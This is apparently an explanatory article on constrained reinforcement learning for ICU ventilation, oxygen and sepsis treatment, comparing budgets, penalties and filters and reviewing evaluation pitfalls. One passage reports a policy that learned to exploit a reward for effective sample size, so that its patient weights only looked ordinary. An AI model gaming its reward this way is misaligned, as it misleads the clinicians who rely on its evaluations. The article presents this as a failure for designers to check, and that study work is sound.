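A per-patient budget makes more sense when harm builds up towards a known limit, as it does with some drugs. *Beyond Hard Constraints* combines such a budget with a filter. The algorithm tracks the remaining budget, or a related quantity when outcomes are uncertain, and removes any action after which no policy could stay within the budget. This could be dangerous for oxygen, because a patient with a budget of four steps of high oxygen would lose access to it at the fifth, even at an SpO2 of 84.

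Designers can avoid much of this by counting only unjustified use against the budget. If a step at high oxygen uses 1 unit only when SpO2 is 92 or above, the woman's treatment uses none while she is at 90, whether the limit applies to her or to the group.

### Budgets in sepsis treatment

Liang and colleagues used a conditional cost of this kind, counting a step only when the treatment broke a sepsis guideline. Their budget was 10 per cent, averaged over steps and patients. The budget more than halved violations, to 7.8 per cent for the policy that used measurements alone and 5.3 per cent for the one with the fuller patient description. The clinicians' rate was 7.9 per cent.

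Clinicians were therefore already within the budget, and both constrained policies ended well below it. In theory, if a policy exceeds the budget when unconstrained, adding the constraint should bring it close to the limit, because the policy could use any remaining allowance to earn more reward. Perhaps the weight had not finished adjusting, or the policy behaved differently on the test patients. In either case, the constraint was stricter in practice than a limit of 10.

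The constraint lowered the estimated value by 0.009 with measurements alone and by 0.017 with the fuller description. Since survival scores +1 and death −1, these losses correspond to roughly half a percentage point and one percentage point of survival. Both are small compared with the gap of more than 0.13 between the constrained policy with the fuller description and the clinicians, but one extra death per hundred patients would be a serious harm to accept for following a guideline, if the estimate were accurate. With the fuller description, the constrained policy's value of 0.662 is also below the confidence interval for the unconstrained policy (0.673 to 0.686), so chance may not explain all of the loss. Some violations may have helped patients, or off-policy evaluation may overrate them.

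A budget can also apply to a measurement. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, required blood lactate to stay at or below 8.5 mmol/L with high probability throughout treatment, a limit they chose as a sign of severe derangement. The policy sets oxygen, fluids and vasopressors and can choose when to review the patient next, up to a maximum number of reviews. Because lactate can rise between reviews, the method leaves a safety margin below the limit at each one.

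The policies were tested in a simulator built around one representative MIMIC-III patient. The table gives results for a maximum of eight reviews. "Stepped up when needed" is the share of moments with low urine output or an SpO2 below 92 per cent when the policy increased treatment.

| Algorithm | Lactate constraint | Review times | Stayed within lactate limit (%) | Stepped up when needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
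| CPO | Yes | Chosen by policy | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| PCPO | Yes | Chosen by policy | 99.6 | 16.0 |
| CPO | Yes | Evenly spaced | 0.6 | 53.4 |
| PCPO | Yes | Evenly spaced | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| SAC | No | Chosen by policy | 25.8 | 1.2 |
| TRPO | No | Chosen by policy | 3.2 | 71.6 |

With evenly spaced reviews, the constrained policies broke the limit in nearly every simulated course. Training a policy with a constraint is therefore not enough to make the policy satisfy it. The test was deliberately harder than the training, with much larger random disturbances, which may have contributed to the violations.

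The first two rows matter more for aggressive care. Both policies kept lactate within the limit almost every time, but one increased treatment in 88 per cent of the moments that called for it and the other in 16 per cent. If Wang and colleagues had reported only lactate, they would have made the two policies look equally good. Designers who set a budget on harm should also measure how often the policy gives aggressive treatment to patients who need it.

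These results depend heavily on the simulator. Its basic equations assume that vasopressors raise lactate and fluids lower it, and a lactate limit discourages vasopressors partly because of that assumption. A learned correction can change this, but one representative patient provides little evidence of whether the correction is right.

### Is a budget easier to justify than a weight?

The best argument for a budget is that doctors can understand it. Intensive care doctors can interpret "high oxygen in at most 10 per cent of steps", but they would need the rest of the reward function to interpret "a penalty of 0.75".

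A budget also needs less retuning than a fixed weight. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, a fixed penalty of 0.75 becomes a tenth as strict. With a budget, the algorithm raises the weight to about 7.5 and arrives at the same policy. A 10 per cent budget also stays equally strict when the step length changes, while a fixed weight does not.

Measuring safety separately from reward also makes the results easier to interpret. The sepsis environment in *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), built for comparing treatment policies, reports organ function and lactate safety separately, so a good result on one can't mask a poor result on the other, as it can in a single combined score.

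But someone still has to choose the 10 per cent limit, and current practice doesn't determine what it should be. The two earlier estimates of how often clinicians use high oxygen, about 6 and 26 per cent, come from the same database, so a designer who set the budget at the clinicians' rate could defend either. Some of that oxygen was also unnecessary, so even an accurate rate would be the wrong target.

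The right budget also changes with the patients. If two of the ten need high oxygen next month, a 10 per cent budget is too small. A fixed penalty handles this better because each patient gets high oxygen whenever the expected benefit outweighs the penalty, regardless of how many others need it.

Designers usually stop adjusting the penalty weight before they release a policy, so a policy trained on a 10 per cent budget would also give more oxygen on a sicker ward and exceed its budget there. That is probably better for the patients, but the hospital cannot rely on the policy to stay within 10 per cent.

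A budget is easier to explain than a weight but no easier to justify, at least when it counts every use of a setting. A budget on unjustified use is more defensible, because patients who need the setting don't compete for it. It should still be above zero, since records often omit the reasons for a doctor's decision. Designers can also report the algorithm's final weight and explain to doctors what it means. If the reward counts steps in range, a final weight of 0.4 means that a penalized use of the setting must raise the chance of adequate saturation by more than 40 percentage points to be worthwhile. Few doctors would accept that, even if a budget of 10 per cent had sounded reasonable.

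### Choosing between them

Designers can combine these methods. A ventilation system, for example, could ban breaths above 15 mL/kg, forbid lowering oxygen while SpO2 is below 88%, and use a conditional penalty for unnecessary oxygen.

| Method | Choose it when | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Doctors cannot describe a patient who should get the setting | The policy never recommends it | Any exception the designers missed goes untreated |
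| Conditional filter | A guideline gives both the setting and the condition, and the records contain the condition reliably | Every recommendation follows the written rule | A wrong or outdated reading can block necessary treatment |
| Step limit | Sudden changes are dangerous and reviews are frequent | No recommendation is more than one band from the current setting | Slower rescue, and no cap on the final setting |
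| Fixed penalty | Some patients need the setting, and doctors can say how much benefit justifies it | Nothing | The right weight depends on the reward, the step length and how long patients need the setting |
| Group budget | The problem is overuse across a unit, and the mix of patients is stable | Average use stays within the limit, if the cost estimate is right and the patients are similar | Patients compete, and those with long needs may lose |
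| Per-patient budget | Harm builds up to a known limit in each patient | No patient exceeds the limit, if the model of the patient is right | Treatment stops when the budget runs out |
| Limit on a measurement | The measurement signals danger and treatment can control it | The measurement stays in range with a chosen probability, if the model of the patient is right | A policy can meet the limit and still undertreat |

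## Checking the learned policy before anyone relies on it

A penalty can work as written and still produce a policy that withholds oxygen from patients who need it. Designers can catch many of these failures by looking at what the trained policy recommends. The simplest checks use only the recorded patient states and don't require estimating how patients would have fared under the policy.

### Splitting aggressive settings by need

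In a hypothetical example with 1,000 recorded steps, 100 are from patients with severe hypoxaemia (dangerously low blood oxygen). Two policies each recommend high oxygen in 50 steps.

| Policy | High oxygen in the 100 severe steps | High oxygen in the other 900 steps | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 5% |
| B | 5 (5%) | 45 (5%) | 5% |

The overall rate doesn't show the difference between the two policies. Policy B treats 5 per cent of each group, as it would if it picked steps at random. Policy A never gives high oxygen unnecessarily, but it leaves half of the severe steps below the threshold, and a doctor should review those 50 cases. The 11.75 per cent that Lee and colleagues reported for their penalised network is an overall rate, so it could come from either pattern.

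If the definition of need depends on SpO2 alone, a patient whose reading is 93% only because she is on an FiO2 of 0.8 counts as having no need. The PF ratio avoids this because it accounts for FiO2.

Comparing how often the policy and the clinicians use each setting can miss differences in how they treat individual patients, just as an overall rate can. Yousuf and colleagues found that the spread of tidal volumes looked similar for clinicians and for their trained policies. They then scored how typical each recommended volume was, given the patient's state and the other settings, with higher scores meaning closer to clinical practice. One policy scored −11.77 and another −167.77, so their choices for individual patients differed greatly despite the similar spread.

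### Settings bunched just below the threshold

A fixed penalty that starts at 10 mL/kg gives the policy an incentive to recommend 9.9 mL/kg. To check for this, designers can plot the policy's recommendations in narrow bands and look for a spike just below the threshold with a gap above it. A spike suggests that the policy is choosing the dose to stay under the cut-off rather than to suit the patient's condition. The first cases to review are patients with a low SpO2 on an FiO2 just under 0.6.

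Moving the threshold and retraining can test whether the penalty is causing a spike. If the FiO2 threshold goes from 0.6 to 0.7 and the spike moves with it, the penalty is the likely cause. The spike alone is not proof, because VentAI had no oxygen penalty and still chose an FiO2 of 0.50 to 0.55 more than twice as often as clinicians did.

Wide bands can hide bunching within them, and someone has to convert a recommended band into a number. Yousuf and colleagues tested this conversion with a policy that scored −0.38 for typicality across all its settings. They sorted its recommendations into bands, then converted the bands back into numbers. The score fell to about −36 when they used the most common value in each band, and to about −2,453 when they picked a value at random within the band. The check should therefore use the numbers that would be sent to the ventilator.

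### Scoring outcomes without the penalty

A penalised policy has an unfair advantage on any score that includes the penalty, because training optimised it for that score. Designers can separate the two parts:

V(full) = V(outcome) − λ V(cost)

V(outcome) is the expected total of the outcome rewards, V(cost) is the expected number of penalised steps, and λ is the penalty weight. Any discount applies to both. Here is a made-up comparison with a weight of 0.75:

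| Policy | Outcome score | Penalised steps | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the penalty | 3.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Trained without it | 4.0 | 4 | 1.0 |

The penalised policy has a higher full score but worse outcomes. That could be acceptable if the outcome score misses some lung damage, but doctors can only judge this if they see both scores. Festor and colleagues did not separate the two for the AI Clinician, so the drop in its estimated value was hard to interpret.

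Roggeveen and colleagues also checked whether policies did well only under the reward used to train them. They trained models with six different balances between short-term and long-term rewards, then scored each policy under the other five. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the first evaluation, but 44 per cent of those failed when the balance changed. Because there is so little evidence for any particular balance, a policy that does well under only one is a poor candidate.

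### Raising the weight until needed care disappears

Designers can also retrain the policy at a series of penalty weights and record needed and unneeded use at each one. These results are made up, and use the same 1,000 steps as before:

| Penalty weight | High oxygen in the 100 severe steps | High oxygen in the other 900 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 88 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 85 | 60 |
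| 0.4 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 5 |

Up to a weight of 0.2, the penalty removes mostly unneeded oxygen. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it starts to reduce oxygen for patients who need it. A sensible designer would stay well below that point, since it will vary with the patients and the training run. If needed and unneeded use both fall as soon as the weight rises above zero, no weight will work, and the designer must either make the penalty conditional or give the policy a better description of the patient.

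Lee and colleagues trained their trees at a weight of zero and at one penalised setting, where high oxygen had already disappeared, so their results don't show the weight at which this happened. A simulator allows a wider comparison. Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, tested seven offline algorithms and tried five reward functions to see how the reward changes behaviour. Two of the algorithms met guidelines for removing the breathing tube better than the physicians' policy did, especially in the sickest patients. A penalty on oxygen would need its own measure, because a policy can do well on tube removal and still undertreat someone with an SpO2 of 84%.

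### When the records already make high oxygen look harmful

If the policy in the zero-weight row, which was trained without any penalty, already withholds high oxygen from patients with severe hypoxaemia, a smaller penalty can't fix the problem.

One possible cause is *confounding by indication*, in which a treatment looks harmful because doctors give it to the sickest patients. In this invented group of 1,000 patients, high oxygen saves lives among the very sick and makes no difference to the rest.

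| Patients | Oxygen | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sick | High | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| Very sick | Lower | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Less sick | High | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Less sick | Lower | 720 | 72 | 10% |
| Everyone | High | 240 | 72 | 30% |
| Everyone | Lower | 760 | 92 | 12% |

Unless the state shows which patients are very sick, the algorithm can't compare equally sick patients, and high oxygen looks two and a half times as deadly as lower oxygen. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, high oxygen then starts about 36 points behind, although it should be 20 points ahead for the very sick. A penalty on high oxygen makes this error larger.

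The penalty can count harm twice even when the records are good. If high oxygen injures lungs, it caused some of the deaths in the records, and a survival reward already reflects those deaths. Ideally, the penalty weight would cover only harm that the other reward terms miss, such as lung damage in patients who survive.

Roggeveen and colleagues found a fault of this general kind in a model that had passed all of their numerical tests. The model assigned distinctly low Q-values to a PEEP of 10 to 14 combined with an FiO2 of 80 to 100 per cent. They say this bias could disqualify the model from clinical use. Patients on such settings are usually very ill, so confounding is a plausible explanation, though the researchers did not test for it.

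Confounding also affects studies that compare patients by how closely their care matched a policy. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses VentPilot, a ventilator system that its developers tested on past records from Seoul and the Mayo Clinic. After statistical weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. But doctors may agree with the algorithm more often when a patient is easy to manage, and weighting can correct only for recorded differences between patients.

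An *E-value* is the strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study of a reinforcement learning model for timing the drug vasopressin in septic shock. The study projected lower mortality if doctors had followed the model (odds ratio 0.81). The guide uses an E-value of 1.46 as its example. At that value, a factor that raised both the chance of treatment and the risk of death by about half would be enough to explain away the result. In the made-up table, being very sick makes high oxygen eight times as likely and death at least four times as likely, so a hidden factor that strong is easy to imagine.

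### How many patients an estimate depends on

Even without confounding, an estimate can depend on very few patients. *Importance sampling*, the patient-weighting method mentioned earlier, divides the policy's probability of choosing the recorded setting at each step by the clinicians' probability of choosing it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay.

The product shrinks or grows quickly. Suppose a policy recommends exactly one setting at each step and doctors choose that setting 80 per cent of the time. If the matches are independent, about 18 patients in 1,000 receive treatment that matches the policy at all 18 steps of a 72-hour stay, and everyone else gets a weight of zero.

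If the weights w add up to 1, the effective sample size (ESS) is approximately

ESS = 1 / Σ w²

With 1,000 equal weights, the ESS is 1,000. If one patient has all the weight, it is 1.

Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, show that an estimate can mislead when the effective sample size (ESS) is low. They used data from 7,281 ventilated patients in MIMIC-IV to train and test policies for choosing driving pressure, with a survival reward of ±100. One policy had a high estimated value on 1,457 test patients, but two of those patients had weights of 0.46 and 0.25, which alone put the ESS below four. Removing these two patients made the estimate much less certain.

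They also repeated the training 40 times with different random splits of the data. The policies' estimated values had a standard deviation of 53 points, and nearly half of the policies did no better than the clinicians. Reporting only the best of the 40 would have suggested a large improvement over the clinicians. Volkers and colleagues criticise Peine and colleagues for recommending clinical trials of VentAI without reporting the effective sample size.

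Keeping a policy close to clinicians' decisions raises the effective sample size (ESS). When Volkers and colleagues added a penalty for departing from those decisions, their estimates of the policies' performance became more reliable. On new patients, the policies' average advantage over the clinicians was close to zero at every penalty strength tested, and no policy consistently outperformed the clinicians.

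They also tried rewarding a high ESS directly, but the policy learned to exploit this reward. For one patient, it gave the recorded first setting a probability of 0.04, against the clinicians' 0.71, then offset this by strongly favouring the recorded settings at most later steps. The ratios nearly cancelled, so the patient's weight looked ordinary. Almost every patient seemed to count equally on the training data, but on the test data the ESS was only about a tenth of the number of patients.

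For a penalised policy, the ESS among patients with severe hypoxaemia is more useful than the overall ESS. A policy could match doctors' decisions for nearly everyone else and so have a high overall ESS, even though the estimate for the patients the penalty affects most depends on two or three people.

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't use these weights, but it has a similar problem with unfamiliar treatment. Yousuf and colleagues compared three policies with the clinicians, whose estimated value was −8.83:

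| Policy | Typicality of its choices | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| HybridEDAC | −38.13 | −3.02 |
| FactoredCQL | −28.53 | −5.42 |
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | −6.90 |

Policies appeared better the less they resembled the recorded care. HybridEDAC may be the best of the three, but the records provide the least support for its value.

### T-CQL and its 98 simulated patients

Patients in the records also never respond to the new policy, and no statistic removes this limit. If the policy turns down the oxygen for the woman with pneumonia, the next state in her record still results from what her doctors did. Yu and colleagues therefore tested their policy on simulated patients who respond to each setting.

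Their system, T-CQL, is a version of conservative Q-learning (CQL) that uses a patient's recent history as well as the current state. Training lowers the estimated values of settings that clinicians did not choose, and does so more strongly when the network is less sure about a patient. This adjustment is meant to avoid the excessive caution of standard CQL.

Yu and colleagues trained and tested their policy on 11,585 patients from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. All were on pressure-controlled ventilation, in which clinicians set the pressure of each breath rather than its volume. Every two hours, the policy chooses PEEP, FiO2, breathing rate, inspiratory pressure and the ratio of time breathing in to time breathing out, from 13,440 possible combinations.

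The final reward is +1 for survival at 90 days and −1 for death. Before that, each step earns

r = 0.5 (A − A′) / A_max + 0.5 (D − D′) / D_max

Here A is the APACHE II severity score and D is the driving pressure. A′ and D′ are their values at the next step, and the denominators are the highest values in the data. If the highest driving pressure were 40 cmH2O, lowering it from 20 to 12 would add 0.1 to the reward, as much as raising the chance of survival by 5 percentage points.

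This reward favors gentler ventilation without setting a threshold, so settings have no cutoff to bunch below. But because it scores changes rather than levels, the policy loses no reward for keeping a patient at a driving pressure of 20 for three days. A penalty on the level would apply at every step. The reward also has no term for high oxygen.

For the test, the team calibrated its 98 digital twins to data from patients in Aachen. A twin met the safety limits if its blood oxygen pressure was at least 60 mmHg, its carbon dioxide pressure at most 60 mmHg and its peak airway pressure at most 35 cmH2O. The patient counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

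| Policy | Estimated value (FQE) | Met the safety limits (%) | Twins out of 98 | Lowered driving pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (MIMIC) | 0.46 | 43.88 | 43 | 37.76 |
| DDQN, without conservative training | – | 22.45 | 22 | 20.41 |
| BCQ, restricted to familiar actions | 0.63 | 41.83 | 41 | 40.82 |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.69 | 34 | 33.67 |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 47.96 | 47 | 44.90 |

DeepVent, whose reward was based on survival and illness severity, had a much higher estimated value than the clinicians but met the safety limits less often. BCQ also had a higher estimated value but did no better on the twins. A designer who relied on fitted Q-evaluation would have preferred both to current practice.

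Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that off-policy evaluation is unreliable. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two tests also measure different things. The estimated value is based on a reward for survival and for changes in severity and driving pressure, while the limits apply to the levels of blood gases and peak airway pressure. The twins also represent different patients from those in the records, and the clinicians' row shows how the MIMIC doctors' policy performed on the twins, not how doctors in Aachen would have treated those patients.

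T-CQL beat the clinicians by four twins out of 98, too few to show that it would do better on other patients. Yu and colleagues' ranges describe variation between five training runs, not between patients. The study also compares whole systems, so it can't show how much the driving-pressure reward contributed.

More than half of the twins failed to meet the limits even under T-CQL. The reason for each failure would be the most useful detail for a study of penalties. A twin with too little oxygen may have been undertreated, and one with too high an airway pressure may have been overtreated, but both count as the same failure in the combined rate. The rate also includes no limit on FiO2, so a policy could give every twin pure oxygen without failing for that reason. Reporting each limit separately, along with FiO2, would fix both problems.

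Still, this is a stronger test than running the policy in a simulator built from the training records. Nonalgorithmic, citing a 2026 review of digital twins, warns that testing a policy in the simulator used to optimise it cannot confirm that the policy works. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by training on American records and testing on twins calibrated to German patients. Designers of a penalised policy could do the same, and include a twin of a patient who needs high oxygen for three days.

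### How far bedside testing has gone

IntelliLung has gone further than the other ventilator systems described here. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a planned 530 patients in Germany, Spain and Poland, which began recruiting in May 2025 and should finish at the end of 2027. The software makes recommendations from live data, but doctors never see them, so they cannot affect care. The study will test whether the system works with messy hospital data and how often its recommendations match doctors' decisions.

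The main measure is the share of time that the doctors' settings fall within the recommended ranges. Theilen and colleagues have set no pass mark, and they say that agreement does not prove that a recommendation is correct. Agreement can also be easy to achieve. In Volkers and colleagues' data, 53 per cent of decisions left the driving pressure band unchanged over eight hours, so a program that always recommended the current settings would often agree with the doctors. The secondary measures in Theilen and colleagues' study should be more informative, because they include whether the software and the doctors change a setting in the same direction, and how far apart in time they do so.

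The team also plans to compare ventilator-free days and deaths between patients with high and low agreement. They call this analysis exploratory, and it could be confounded in the same way as VentPilot's. For a policy with a penalty, it would help to report agreement on oxygen separately for patients with severe hypoxaemia.

The version being tested uses a form of conservative Q-learning. In their 2025 paper, Yousuf and colleagues thought clinicians were more likely to adopt HybridIQL because its choices were closest to the clinicians' own.

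Doctors have used other kinds of decision support at the bedside. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* describes six clinical studies of 40 to 2,536 patients each. Half assigned patients at random, and three of the six found better outcomes. Most took place at a single centre.

Better ventilator settings do not necessarily improve patient outcomes. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), a larger trial, tested a commercial system that adjusts the ventilator automatically from live measurements, without reinforcement learning. The analysis covered 1,201 patients in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The automated group had better ventilation quality, but its median of 16.7 ventilator-free days was not significantly different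 from the 16.3 with conventional care. Deaths at 28 days did not differ either. A learned policy could likewise keep more patients within the safety limits without getting them off the ventilator sooner. Only a trial in which doctors act on the policy's advice can show whether it shortens their time on the ventilator.
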